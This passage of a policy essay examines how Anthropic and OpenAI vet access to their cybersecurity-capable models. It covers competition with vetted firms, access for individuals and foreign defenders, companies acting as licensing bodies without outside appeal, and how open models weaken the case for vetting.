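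Anthropic now competes with some of the companies it vets. Its product Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. Other firms can apply to build defensive products with the model, but not yet products that let customers give it instructions. This limit may have a sound safety reason, since those customers would be using the model without having passed Anthropic's checks, but competitors cannot verify that safety is the reason.

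Individuals and small organisations have better access than they did in April. They can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and the price of the strongest model has fallen by about two-thirds since Mythos Preview. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, although independent researchers have long found serious flaws by writing exploits.

Foreign defenders' chances of getting access depend partly on whether Washington trusts their country. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. A hospital in a country that Washington distrusts would have much less chance, although criminals attack hospitals there too. Anthropic's concern that a government could compel an organisation to share its access is a fair reason for caution,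 given China's law on reporting flaws.

Even friendly countries can't rely on access. Customers abroad lost Mythos 5 through no fault of their own when the US government blocked foreign use in June, and Anthropic later restored it first to a set of American organisations. The best reply to this objection is that repairs to widely used software usually reach everyone. A hospital in Shanghai benefits from a safer version of Linux whether or not it can use Mythos, but it gets no help with software its own staff wrote.

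#### Private companies as licensing bodies

An American exporter applies for a licence to an agency that works under published regulations, but an AI company can refuse a defender without giving detailed reasons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. The Ninth Circuit objected to similar discretion in the encryption rules, but the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so that objection has no obvious legal force here.

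The companies can reply that they built the models and nobody has a right to use them without safeguards. They can also decide quickly. Most government agencies would find it hard to match the two-day target for Defense Access, and a company can change its rules as soon as it notices a new kind of misuse. Many defenders would probably prefer company checks to waiting for a legislature to create a licensing body.

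Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body combining companies and government might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which gives the decision some public authority but makes foreign applicants depend on American officials. OpenAI has given government institutes in the United States and Britain access to one of its cybersecurity models so they can test its abilities and safeguards, but the institutes don't review refusals.

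#### Open models

Companies cannot cut off access for someone who has downloaded an open model and runs it at home. As these models improve, vetting will stop fewer attackers but will still burden honest applicants.

The companies' best answer is that the strongest open models are still some months behind their own. While that gap lasts, vetting keeps the most capable tools away from many attackers, particularly those who lack the skill to make up for a weaker model. By the same reasoning, a company should loosen its restrictions on a capability once open models can match it, because the restrictions then mostly inconvenience defenders. Anthropic has widened access several times since April, but neither company has published a rule for deciding when a capability no longer needs vetting.
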